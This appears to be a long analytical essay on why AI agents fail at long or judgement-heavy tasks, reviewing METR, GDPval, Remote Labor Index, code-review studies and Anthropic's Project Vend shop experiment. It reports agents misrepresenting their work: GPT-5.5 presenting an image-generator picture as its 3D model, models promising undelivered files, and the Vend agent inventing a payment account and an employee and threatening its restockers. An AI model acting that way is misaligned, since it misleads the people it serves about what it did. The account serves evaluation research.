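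GPT-5 solved about two-thirds of the tasks at least once in six attempts, so it would have solved that share with a perfect checker to pick out the successful attempts. It solved about one-third on all six. The tasks it never solved suggest a missing ability, and those it solved only sometimes suggest inconsistency. Six attempts are too few to separate these groups cleanly, since an agent that succeeds on a task 90% of the time has a 53% chance of passing all six.

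### When the model has the plan and the facts

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate execution errors from other causes of failure on long tasks. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number to each of a list of five-letter words. In every turn, the model received one or more of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. If "apple" is 14 and "grape" is −3, the total goes from 0 to 14 to 11. Because the dictionary supplies the knowledge and the sequence of words supplies the plan, a wrong total can come only from faulty execution.

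Their starting point was a formula. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never recovers from a mistake, the number of steps at which its chance of a perfect run drops to half is

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

Ord's half-life, counted in steps, is the task length H at which a model succeeds half the time. H is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%. A gain of less than one percentage point, which would look trivial on a benchmark of short questions, multiplies H by ten.

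In the experiment, p did not stay constant. Accuracy on each new step fell in all the models as the run continued. Most of them made no mistakes on the first step, but even the best of the initial group, Qwen3-32B, gave the wrong total more than half the time within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for longer than smaller ones that were equally good at a single step.

Two possible reasons were the growing amount of text the model had to read and the presence of its own mistakes in that text. To separate these, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a step as correct if the model added properly to the previous total, even when that total was wrong. Accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Larger models did better with a long, error-free history, but errors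 still lowered their accuracy.

Codex showed a similar effect, writing worse code when given buggy examples. A model trained to produce plausible continuations of text may follow a record full of mistakes with more mistakes. On a long task, the model writes that record itself, so a chance mistake early on makes later ones more likely.

Reasoning models did not show the effect. When Qwen3 models reasoned in writing before answering each turn, their accuracy at turn 100 was about the same however many errors the history contained. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to aim for a right answer instead of a likely continuation. They also point out that the test removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models approached each turn afresh. Reasoning models could also handle far more steps in a single turn. Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, and GPT-5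 managed more than 1,000.

These results make inconsistent execution a good explanation for some failures of older models on long tasks. They also show that reasoning reduces this inconsistency without supplying new facts. But adding up numbers with no way to check the total is less forgiving than most programming, where an agent can run its tests, see an error message and go back to fix the mistake. Ord noticed that people's success rates on METR's tasks fell more slowly with task length than his model predicts, and suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. An agent that recovers well from mistakes can complete long tasks even if its individual steps are unreliable.

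### Errors that scatter

*The Hot Mess of AI*, in which Hägele and colleagues split errors into bias and variance, covered science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks, and questions about a model's own attitudes, such as whether it would accept being shut down. For each one they computed variance's share of the error, which they call incoherence:

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

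A model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores 0%, and one that picks at random among four options scores 50%.

Incoherence rose as models reasoned or acted for longer. Question difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain this, because a model's errors were also much more scattered on attempts where it happened to reason for longer than usual about the same question. Giving models a larger reasoning budget made them only slightly more coherent. Averaging several answers helped more, but that isn't possible for irreversible actions such as deleting a file. The results of Sinha and colleagues suggest one way scatter could grow with length, since two runs that differ by a single early error would drift further apart.

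Larger models were more coherent only on the easier questions. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models of different sizes to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, which means they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to do so consistently.

From these results, the paper predicts that the failures of very capable AI will resemble industrial accidents. RobertM replied on the forum LessWrong in February 2026 that the paper overstated its case, with good reason. Incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If bias² falls from 0.20 to 0.02 and variance from 0.10 to 0.05, total error drops from 0.30 to 0.07, but incoherence rises from 33% to 71%. The remaining systematic errors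 could still be the dangerous ones.

The choice of tasks matters more. Chemistry questions and programming problems give a model little incentive to aim for anything but the right answer, so scattered failures on them show that it is inconsistent at the limit of its ability. Testing how consistently it would pursue another aim, such as satisfying a grader, requires tasks that reward that aim. The questions about a model's attitudes come closer to testing this, but they record what a model writes about itself rather than what it does over a long task.

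METR's results for GPT-5 also complicate this account. On a pass-or-fail test, tasks that the agent failed every time count entirely as bias. If the tasks with mixed results had an average success rate of 50%, variance would make up at most a sixth of the total error near GPT-5's horizon. Part of the disagreement comes from the scoring, because a pass-or-fail test treats two different broken programs as the same failure. Pass-or-fail scoring is still the useful measure for a user deciding whether to try again. It suggests that another attempt at many of the failed tasks would have been wasted.

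### Tasks that need judgement

A program can grade nearly every task in METR's original suite. For the November update, METR added some AI research tasks whose results only people can judge. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems for METR's researchers to score. METR's employees found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

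METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier models had been "clearly below the bar". Apparently, a design can meet this minimum standard and still not be one METR would use. There are also few such tasks, and Matt Putz of METR expects that it will remain hard to establish trends on them.

Missing context could explain some of the failure at designing evaluations. METR's staff know which evaluations they already have, which ideas they have tried and what they are worried about, so a competent outsider might also produce nothing they wanted. Testing human experts with only the briefing the models had would show how much this matters. Missing context is a weaker explanation for the philosophical task, where nearly everything a judge needs is in the argument itself. Inconsistency doesn't explain either result well, because an agent that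 sometimes designed good evaluations should have produced at least one useful design, unless METR collected very few. The most natural explanation for both results is that the ability is missing or weak.

OpenAI has found similar unevenness in its own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks on inference, the process of running a finished model. A program can test whether inference code is fast and gives the right output, so some work is still too difficult for the agents even when it can be checked automatically.

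In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses data published by OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do in practice. He estimates that the 80% horizon for real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He extrapolated by converting each model's score on a general capability index into a METR horizon, which adds uncertainty. Employees may also have given the agents some impossible tasks, an objection he discusses.

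An 80% horizon of 16 minutes can be consistent with a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was about 11 times its 80% horizon, and the same ratio would put OpenAI's 50% horizon at about three hours, which matches its reported success rate. We would expect success rates to fall this slowly with task length if the agent fails at a few kinds of work regardless of length. Those failures would lower the 80% horizon to minutes, even though the agent still completes many tasks that take hours.

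### Proofs of open problems

Models were solving some of the hardest problems in mathematics at the same time as they were failing to design a useful evaluation. OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) that its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, in October 2026. A day after finding the proof, OpenAI had a version in Lean, a language in which a program can verify every step. In November, the Riemann hypothesis, which is about the distribution of prime numbers, was proved with the help of AI.

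On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The question had been open since the late 1970s. The result means that no formula-like procedure with a manageable number of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a quantity similar to the determinant of a matrix. A day later OpenAI's models settled what the researcher Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), called the two big open problems in optimisation.

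These successes were part of a wider pattern. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong author djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. The previous record for a whole year was four. Counterexamples, which might require less insight, made up a fifth of the AI results among the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

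Models have found long proofs, which a single false step can ruin, so they can clearly produce very long pieces of correct work. They must also have some judgement about which approaches are promising, at least in mathematics, because nobody could find such proofs by trying every possible sequence of steps.

### What a grader contributes

Automatic checks provide a reward for reinforcement learning during training, and they let people discard failed results when using the model.

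The second advantage could make a system that produces proofs look more reliable than it is. Suppose a system can prove a certain theorem in one attempt out of 1,000. With 3,000 attempts and a proof checker, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one valid proof, and nobody has to read the other attempts. No such checker exists for 3,000 designs for an AI evaluation, so a person would have to read them or a model would have to judge them. METR's philosophical task tested this kind of judgement, and the models did worse than people. Weak judgement therefore limits models both when they produce this kind of work and when they select the best of it.

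Picking the best of several runs cannot explain METR's long horizons, however, because METR counts all six runs of each task. An agent may test its own code before it finishes, but its high success rate on long software tasks mostly reflects what it can do in a single run. The difference between this success rate and its results on judgement tasks must come largely from ability, and training is the most likely reason that the ability is uneven.

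*Have AI capabilities accelerated*, from the research institute Epoch AI, gives some support for this. It found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where checking is easy and developers have focused their training. It found no such speed-up on WeirdML V2, in which models solve unusual machine-learning problems without external tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not emphasised. Epoch AI warns that it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to rule out a speed-up. Developers also chose to focus on programming and mathematics partly because answers there are easy to check, so the comparison can't separate the effect of easy checking from the effect of that focus.

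The lack of a grader and the lack of an ability are compatible explanations here, because reinforcement learning has made models more skilled at tasks it could reward than at tasks it could not. Famous conjectures have a further advantage, since mathematicians had already decided that they were worth proving and stated exactly what would count as success. An evaluation designer has to make both decisions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) described nearly the same division within the company's own laboratory, where agents carried out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person up to a few days, while people set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue.

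Ordinary jobs seem to include enough of this less defined work to matter. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

Opus 5.5's progress at designing evaluations shows that models can improve at such work without a program to grade it. The skill may carry over from mathematics and programming, or developers may have trained it directly, using people or other models as graders. Human graders are slow and expensive. Model graders are fast and cheap, but one that judges arguments less accurately than a person will sometimes reward the wrong argument, and reinforcement learning will then teach the model being trained to produce more like it.

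## Code changes and freelance projects judged by the people who must accept them

In open-source software, someone who wants to change the code submits a proposal called a pull request. Automated tests check it, and then a maintainer, one of the people who look after the project, decides whether to merge it. Most coding benchmarks use only the tests. METR has twice had people review AI-written changes too, and both times the reviewers rejected many that had passed the tests.

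### Passing the tests without being accepted

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large projects. Each task had taken the original developers between 20 minutes and four hours. The agent couldn't see the developers' tests, but its code passed them 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its changes against the projects' standards and found none ready to merge, including the four that had passed the tests.

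| Problem | Changes that failed the tests (11) | Changes that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other weaknesses, such as code that is hard to maintain | 64% | 50% |

The problems other than faults in the core function were about as common in changes that passed as in those that failed. METR's staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a change that had passed, about a third of the time a task originally took. Four changes is a very small sample, though. If half of all such changes were good enough to merge, all four would still be rejected 6% of the time.

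The missing documentation hardly shows that the model couldn't write any, and METR thought a simple reminder might fix many of the faults. Missing context is also an unlikely cause, because both projects discuss their work in public and METR's staff found nothing in the tasks that required private knowledge. The remaining explanations are inconsistency and misdirected effort. Misdirected effort seems more likely, because all four passing changes lacked adequate tests, which looks more regular than random slips, and a model trained mainly to pass other people's tests gets little reward for writing its own. A reader of *METR Research Update*, the LessWrong version of the study, described Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a comment as perhaps the most notorious model for ignoring what users wanted, and asked for a repeat with a different model.

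METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports how project maintainers judged code changes written by five AI models. The changes addressed issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 past issues from open-source projects. Four maintainers from three of those projects judged 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. They also judged 47 human-written changes that the projects had originally merged for the same issues. The maintainers were not told who or what had written the changes.

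The maintainers accepted 68% of the human changes. Some of those rejections must come from taste or shifted standards, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The models' scores averaged 24 percentage points lower than with automatic grading.

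The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejection, and these point to different explanations:

- **The change didn't fix the issue, or had bugs.** This could be a missing ability or an inconsistent one, and a single attempt at each issue can't show which.
- **It broke other code.** Foreseeing this means tracing which parts of a program depend on which. The agent had the whole project to read, so a missing or unsteady ability is more likely than missing context.
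- **The code was poor.** It was too long, for example, or ignored the project's conventions. The ability may well be there, since METR expects better prompting to solve many of these problems.

Newer models' failures were less serious. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the share of accepted changes barely rose, but many changes that would once have failed the tests were now rejected only for code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on code quality, where GPT-5 was clearly weaker than the Anthropic models.

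METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of satisfying a maintainer. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. METR also asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made their reviews more lenient.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that the tests in a pull request often check for one particular solution and may reject others that work. This was rare in METR's sample, where maintainers who reviewed changes that had failed the tests found a valid one for only one issue in 27.

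METR's results only cover models up to 2025, and agents now pass tests far more often. In a coding benchmark from Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a widely used web framework, Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs and solved 20 of the 21 tasks at least once. Each task was run three times, so three of the five failures were on the one task it never solved. The other two were on tasks it solved in other runs, so trying again would help with those.

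### How the Remote Labor Index works

Software has unusually many automatic checks, whereas a client who orders an animation or a floor plan has to look at it. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how often AI agents can satisfy such a client, using a collection of projects that freelancers had already completed. The researchers came mainly from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company.

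The researchers advertised on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work, and paid 358 freelancers an average of $41 for each sample of past work. They left out jobs that involve physical labour, talking to the client or waiting months for a result. After checking 550 projects and adding some from other sources, they kept 240. Each project includes a written brief, the files needed to do the work and the professional's finished product. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200, though some took more than 100 hours and cost over $10,000.

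An agent receives the brief and the files. Three trained evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as the work they had ordered. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's by this standard.

Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed scoring sheets, but found that a design could meet every item and still look amateurish. Their evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but nearly every project failed, and two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of projects would also agree 94% of the time. The agreement rate is therefore weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. The researchers also rechecked every success when they calculated how much money the agents could save, which is a better safeguard.

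In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported much higher rates for three newer models, which also appear on the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

| Agent | Results published | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | October 2025 | 0.8% |
| GPT-5 | October 2025 | 1.7% |
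| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | October 2025 | 2.1% |
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |

The newsletter Import AI (2026) gave Fable 5's score as 16.1% in early July, slightly above the later figure.

### Which failures better tools remove

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the faults in the 2025 work into four groups. One piece of work could have several faults.

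| Fault | Share of AI work | Example | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings made of simple shapes | Missing ability |
| Missing parts | 35.7% | A video of eight seconds instead of eight minutes | Weak tools, or stopping too early |
| Damaged, empty or unusable files | 17.6% | A file that won't open | Failure to check |
| Visual and other inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house that changes between views | Missing ability, or a shortcut |

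The short video shows why these explanations need care. Agents had access to Google's Veo 3, which makes clips of about eight seconds. An eight-minute film would have needed about 60 clips with matching characters and scenery, and the agent may have been unable to produce them. But if it could measure the film's length, it should at least have reported that the film was too short.

When a house changes between views, the cause is probably similar. An architect builds one 3D model and takes pictures of it from several sides, so the pictures match. An agent may instead ask an image generator for each picture separately, a shortcut that hides its inability to build the model.

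The 2026 tests removed several other possible causes of failure. The Center for AI Safety gave each model a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a powerful graphics chip where the work required one. A second agent acted as a demanding client, opening the files and comparing them with the brief. The first agent revised its work until the second accepted it or the money ran out. This review helped because agents tended to overrate their own work.

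These changes make it hard to tell how much of the rise since 2025 came from better models. The spending limit per project went from $30 in the original tests to $50 for most models in 2026, and to $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to use. Better tools and more money evidently brought out some ability the first tests missed, but Fable 5 still failed on 84% of the projects.

Lack of ability best explains most of those remaining failures. The briefs came from professionals who had done the work, and the researchers asked them for any missing details, so missing context should be rare. The critic gave the agents a chance to correct simple slips. But revising one piece of work is different from making several fresh attempts, so inconsistency could still explain some of the failures.

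The finished work also shows gaps in skill. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier AI models, but the small claws that hold the stone were crudely rounded. For another project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom along with a misshapen 3D model. It had made the picture with an image generator instead of from the 3D model, so a client would reasonably call the picture a fake. Better alignment might have led GPT-5.5 to supply an accurate picture, but the client would still have rejected the work because the 3D model was misshapen.

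An experiment with an AI judge suggests why revision doesn't remove these faults. The Center for AI Safety built an agent to replace the human evaluators and adjusted it until it matched their verdicts on older models' work. The agent then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%. The agent couldn't operate the design programs well enough to inspect the work. A critic with the same weakness would stop asking for changes too soon.

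Agents did not succeed less often on projects that had taken the professional longer, so the researchers decided not to calculate time horizons from the results. Agents could finish some artwork and programming in minutes that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe a piece of music or try out a fast-moving game. The results are better explained by agents lacking particular skills than by small errors building up over a long job, because longer projects should have failed more often if such errors were the main problem.

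### GDPval and office work

In the same month as the first Remote Labor Index results, OpenAI researchers reported in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) that models were close to matching professionals. People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a legal document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. On a subset of 220 tasks, other experts compared AI work with a professional's without being told which was which. They rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as the professional's or better 47.6% of the time.

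GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% on GDPval but completed 1.7% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Much of this gap comes from the kind of work in each benchmark. GDPval consists largely of documents, and its prompts give the full context, while the Remote Labor Index includes much more animation, architecture, audio and product design. Remote Labor Index projects are also longer, with a median of 11.5 hours against five hours for the GDPval subset.

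Patwardhan and colleagues grouped the experts' reasons for preferring the human work. The most common reason Claude, Gemini and Grok lost was that they hadn't fully followed the instructions. Gemini and Grok often promised files that they didn't deliver, or ignored the data supplied. GPT-5 followed instructions best and lost mainly because of formatting.

Many of these losses were mild. When other experts reviewed tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they rated about 29% of its work as bad or worse, including about 3% that would have been catastrophic in real use. They preferred GPT-5's work in 23% of cases, and most of the rest was usable but weaker than the professional's. A loss on GDPval is therefore often less serious than a rejection in the Remote Labor Index.

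The researchers then tried to fix GPT-5's formatting with a long set of instructions. It told the model to turn each page into an image, look at it and correct any faults. They also let the model download material from the web and had a second copy of GPT-5 choose the best of four attempts. Several things changed:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that inspected their work as images | 15% | 97% |
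| PDFs with stray black squares | over half | none |
| PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors | 86% | 64% |

The win rate rose by five percentage points. GPT-5 could avoid the black squares once it was told to check, so they were a case of unused ability. But almost two-thirds of the slide files still had glaring errors, even though nearly every agent now looked at its work. GPT-5 lacked the ability either to see these errors or to repair them.

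In another experiment, the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length by leaving out context such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out what the task required. Real requests are often more like the short versions, so GDPval's main scores probably overstate how well the models of 2025 would have done in an office.

Checking also used up most of the time that the models saved. A professional took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review an AI's version. If the professional reviewed one attempt by GPT-5 and did the task alone whenever it was not good enough, the average time was

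4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

where 4.5 minutes is GPT-5's own working time and 0.61 its failure rate. That is only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. With the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, the professional would have finished later than without any help. These sums leave out the cost of serious mistakes that the reviewer misses, but they also assume that the professional never reuses any part of a rejected draft.

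Scores on the public tasks have since risen to around 85%, but some of that progress doesn't carry over to new tasks. Mercor, a company that makes training data and evaluations, extended GDPval with private tasks. Grok 4.6 fell from 86.0% on the public tasks to 61.8% on the private ones, and Opus 5 from 85.6% to 62.9%. Developers may have tuned some models to work that resembles the public set. The private tasks may also be harder, but a difference in difficulty doesn't easily explain why Fable 5 had the lowest public score of five models from 2026, at 78.6%, and the highest private score, at 65.3%.

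### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, argued in June 2025 that models are held back more by their inability to improve with experience than by missing skills of this kind. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, he described spending about 100 hours trying to get models to help with his work, such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. Their first attempts were often passable, but they could not learn his preferences, notice which clips did well or improve over the following months, as a human assistant would have.

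Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by letting a student play one note, sending them away when it goes wrong, and writing instructions for the next student. No instructions would let a beginner play well on the first try. He acknowledged that models learn within a conversation. When he wrote an essay with one, its suggestions improved after he corrected several paragraphs, but the improvement was gone by the next session. He therefore expected existing models to replace less than a quarter of white-collar employment if AI progress stopped.

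Patel was responding to two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, who had told him that companies could automate most white-collar tasks within five years even without better algorithms. They said developers would only have to collect enough data on each job and train models on it. Patel doubted this because so much of what an employee learns is particular to one employer and changes over time.

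The Remote Labor Index is a problem for Patel's argument, at least as a general explanation, because a lack of knowledge about a particular client can't account for most of the agents' failures. Freelancers and agents both usually start without having worked for the client, yet the freelancer produces acceptable work from the brief and the agent usually doesn't. The freelancer does have years of practice in a trade such as architecture or animation, but developers could supply that experience through ordinary training.

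These benchmarks are much weaker evidence about permanent jobs. GDPval excludes tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge or on talking to colleagues, and the Remote Labor Index excludes work in teams. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so high scores would not mean that AI could do whole jobs. Patel could be right about the work these benchmarks leave out, and GPT-5's trouble with the shortened prompts supports him.

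Memory features have since addressed part of the problem. In September 2025, for example, Anthropic released a tool that lets Claude save notes in files and read them in later sessions, so users don't have to repeat every preference. But like the written instructions in Patel's comparison, these notes give the model more information without improving its skill.

A model also has to use what it reads. HANDBOOK.md, a benchmark described in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, gives agents long company policies to follow while they work with internal tools. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scores 52.3%. The agents have the policies in writing, so better memory alone would not fix these failures. Following many rules at once seems to be a separate difficulty.

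### Twice as many code changes

Employees who work with AI can supply much of the missing context themselves. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records for 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that engineers should double their merged pull requests within a year. By the end of the study period, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

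The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests the developers did not reach the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. They worked slightly more days, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature after merging AI-written code.

AI may not have caused the whole increase. He and colleagues compared developers before and after they started using AI with coworkers whose use did not change that month, and found a gain of about 46%. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once, so it could have come from AI tools they shared or from something unrelated.

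The gain was about 12% when a developer started using AI and was larger for those who had used it more. This could be because more productive developers use AI more, or because people learn to work with it. If learning is the reason, users were doing much of the learning that Patel found missing in the models. Gains were much larger in newer code, at 44%, than in code from before 2022, where the estimate was 12% and could have been due to chance. Older code often depends on decisions nobody wrote down, so the models would lack more of the context they need, but it also used older technology, which could also explain the difference.

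In METR's study, maintainers rejected half of the AI changes that passed their tests, while the company kept merging at least 85% of its pull requests. One reason for the difference is that METR's agents worked alone, whereas a developer can correct the AI's code before submitting it. Another is that the company's reviewers were looking less closely.

The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and commented on 21%, down from 39%. AI tools reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than similar changes by the same developer in the same month.

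A low rate of reversals is therefore only moderate evidence of good quality. It makes a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, but it does not reflect unnoticed faults or code that will be hard to change later.

The decline in human review is less clear elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the changes with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active people may have produced it. Among contributors with the strongest signs of automation, the share of changes reviewed fell from about 50% to below 30%.

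### More code than releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. Their findings are reported in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

Both figures can be true even if the AI makes no mistakes. Suppose, for example, a release takes 100 hours of work. Writing code takes 36 of them, and the other 64 go on deciding what to build, reviewing, testing with customers and preparing the launch. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast, the coding takes 13 hours and the release takes 77, so the team can make 30% more releases in the same time.

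| | Coding | Everything else | Total | Releases in 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 36 hours | 64 hours | 100 hours | 10 |
| Coding 2.8 times as fast | 13 hours | 64 hours | 77 hours | 13 |
| Coding takes no time | 0 hours | 64 hours | 64 hours | 15.6 |

The last row shows that even a perfect programmer that did exactly what the team wanted could raise releases by at most 56%, because the remaining 64 hours depend on other people's decisions and time. This kind of bottleneck is due to neither low ability nor misalignment, so the team would gain more from faster decisions or more reviewers than from a better coding model.

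Activity would also rise more than releases if the extra code needed rewriting or added features that no customer wanted, and in those cases the model's ability or aim might be at fault. The figures from Demirer, Musolff and Yang alone can't separate these possibilities. The study by He and colleagues has more direct evidence of a bottleneck, because the researchers could see work piling up with reviewers.

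Unreliable models make the review bottleneck worse because reviewers have to read code more carefully when any part of it may be wrong. But people at the company already reviewed 89% of pull requests before AI wrote much of the code, partly to learn what their colleagues had changed. A more reliable model would make reviews shorter, but people would still have reasons to do them.

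## Shops run by AI agents

A shop has to keep running for months, whereas a code change or a freelance project is finished once someone accepts it. A shop's customers also often want things that would cost its owner money. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, let Claude run a real shop.

### The first phase of Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes a shop that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran for about a month in the company's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The model, which Anthropic nicknamed Claudius, was told that it owned the business, should make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

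The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers on the messaging service Slack. It could search the web and email Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the shelves for an hourly fee. They also acted as the wholesalers, without the agent's knowledge. The full history of the business was too long for the model to read at once, so it kept notes.

The shop lost money. Metal cubes became popular after an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten one, and the agent quoted prices for them without looking up the cost. The shop's value fell most sharply when the agent bought a large batch of cubes and priced them below what it had paid. The agent also let people talk it into giving them discount codes, lowered prices it had already quoted, and gave away some items, including a tungsten cube. One employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount when 99% of the customers were staff.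 The agent agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it offered them again within days.

It also made mistakes unrelated to generosity. For a time it told customers to pay into a Venmo account it had made up. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out.

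On 31 March, the agent described a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee called Sarah. When a real employee objected, it threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed the original contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the cartoon. The next morning it said it would deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees replied that a language model can't wear clothes, and the agent tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security team. It then worked out that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes recorded an imaginary meeting at which security staff had explained the whole thing as a joke, and it went back to normal. Anthropic does not know what set this off. The agent had been given some false information about its situation, including that it was using email when it was really using Slack.

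### Was it too eager to please?

Anthropic suggested that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to grant requests. If so, Claude's effort was misdirected, because the owner wanted a profit and Claude was working for whoever was talking to it.

The direction of the errors gives this some support. The discounts, the gifts and the cheap cubes all favoured the customer, whereas an agent that was only careless with prices should have overcharged about as often as it undercharged. Its short-lived plan to abolish discounts is also consistent with this, because the agent agreed first with the person who criticised them and then with the next people who wanted one.

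Agreeableness does not explain all of these mistakes, though. The agent did not sell the Irn-Bru, which would have pleased the customer and made $85. It also invented a payment account, which helped nobody, and threatened to replace the people who restock the shelves.

Poor memory could explain why the discount codes returned and perhaps why the agent forgot the Irn-Bru, but not why it granted the first discount. Missing tools plausibly caused some losses, since the agent had no proper system for tracking customers and orders. But it could have searched for the price of a tungsten cube, and instead it quoted one without checking. Weak business judgement best explains the Coke Zero mistake, since the agent had every relevant fact and a customer had explained the problem.

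### What changed in the second phase

In December a second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), described a much more successful business. By then Claude Sonnet 4, and later Sonnet 4.5, had replaced the original model, and the shop had expanded to New York and London. It rarely had a week in which it lost money.

The agent now had software to track customers and suppliers, a web browser, and an inventory that always showed what it had paid for each item. It could take payment before placing an order. A second agent, Clothius, designed and sold custom goods such as T-shirts and stress balls. A third, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive, setting sales targets and ruling on financial requests.

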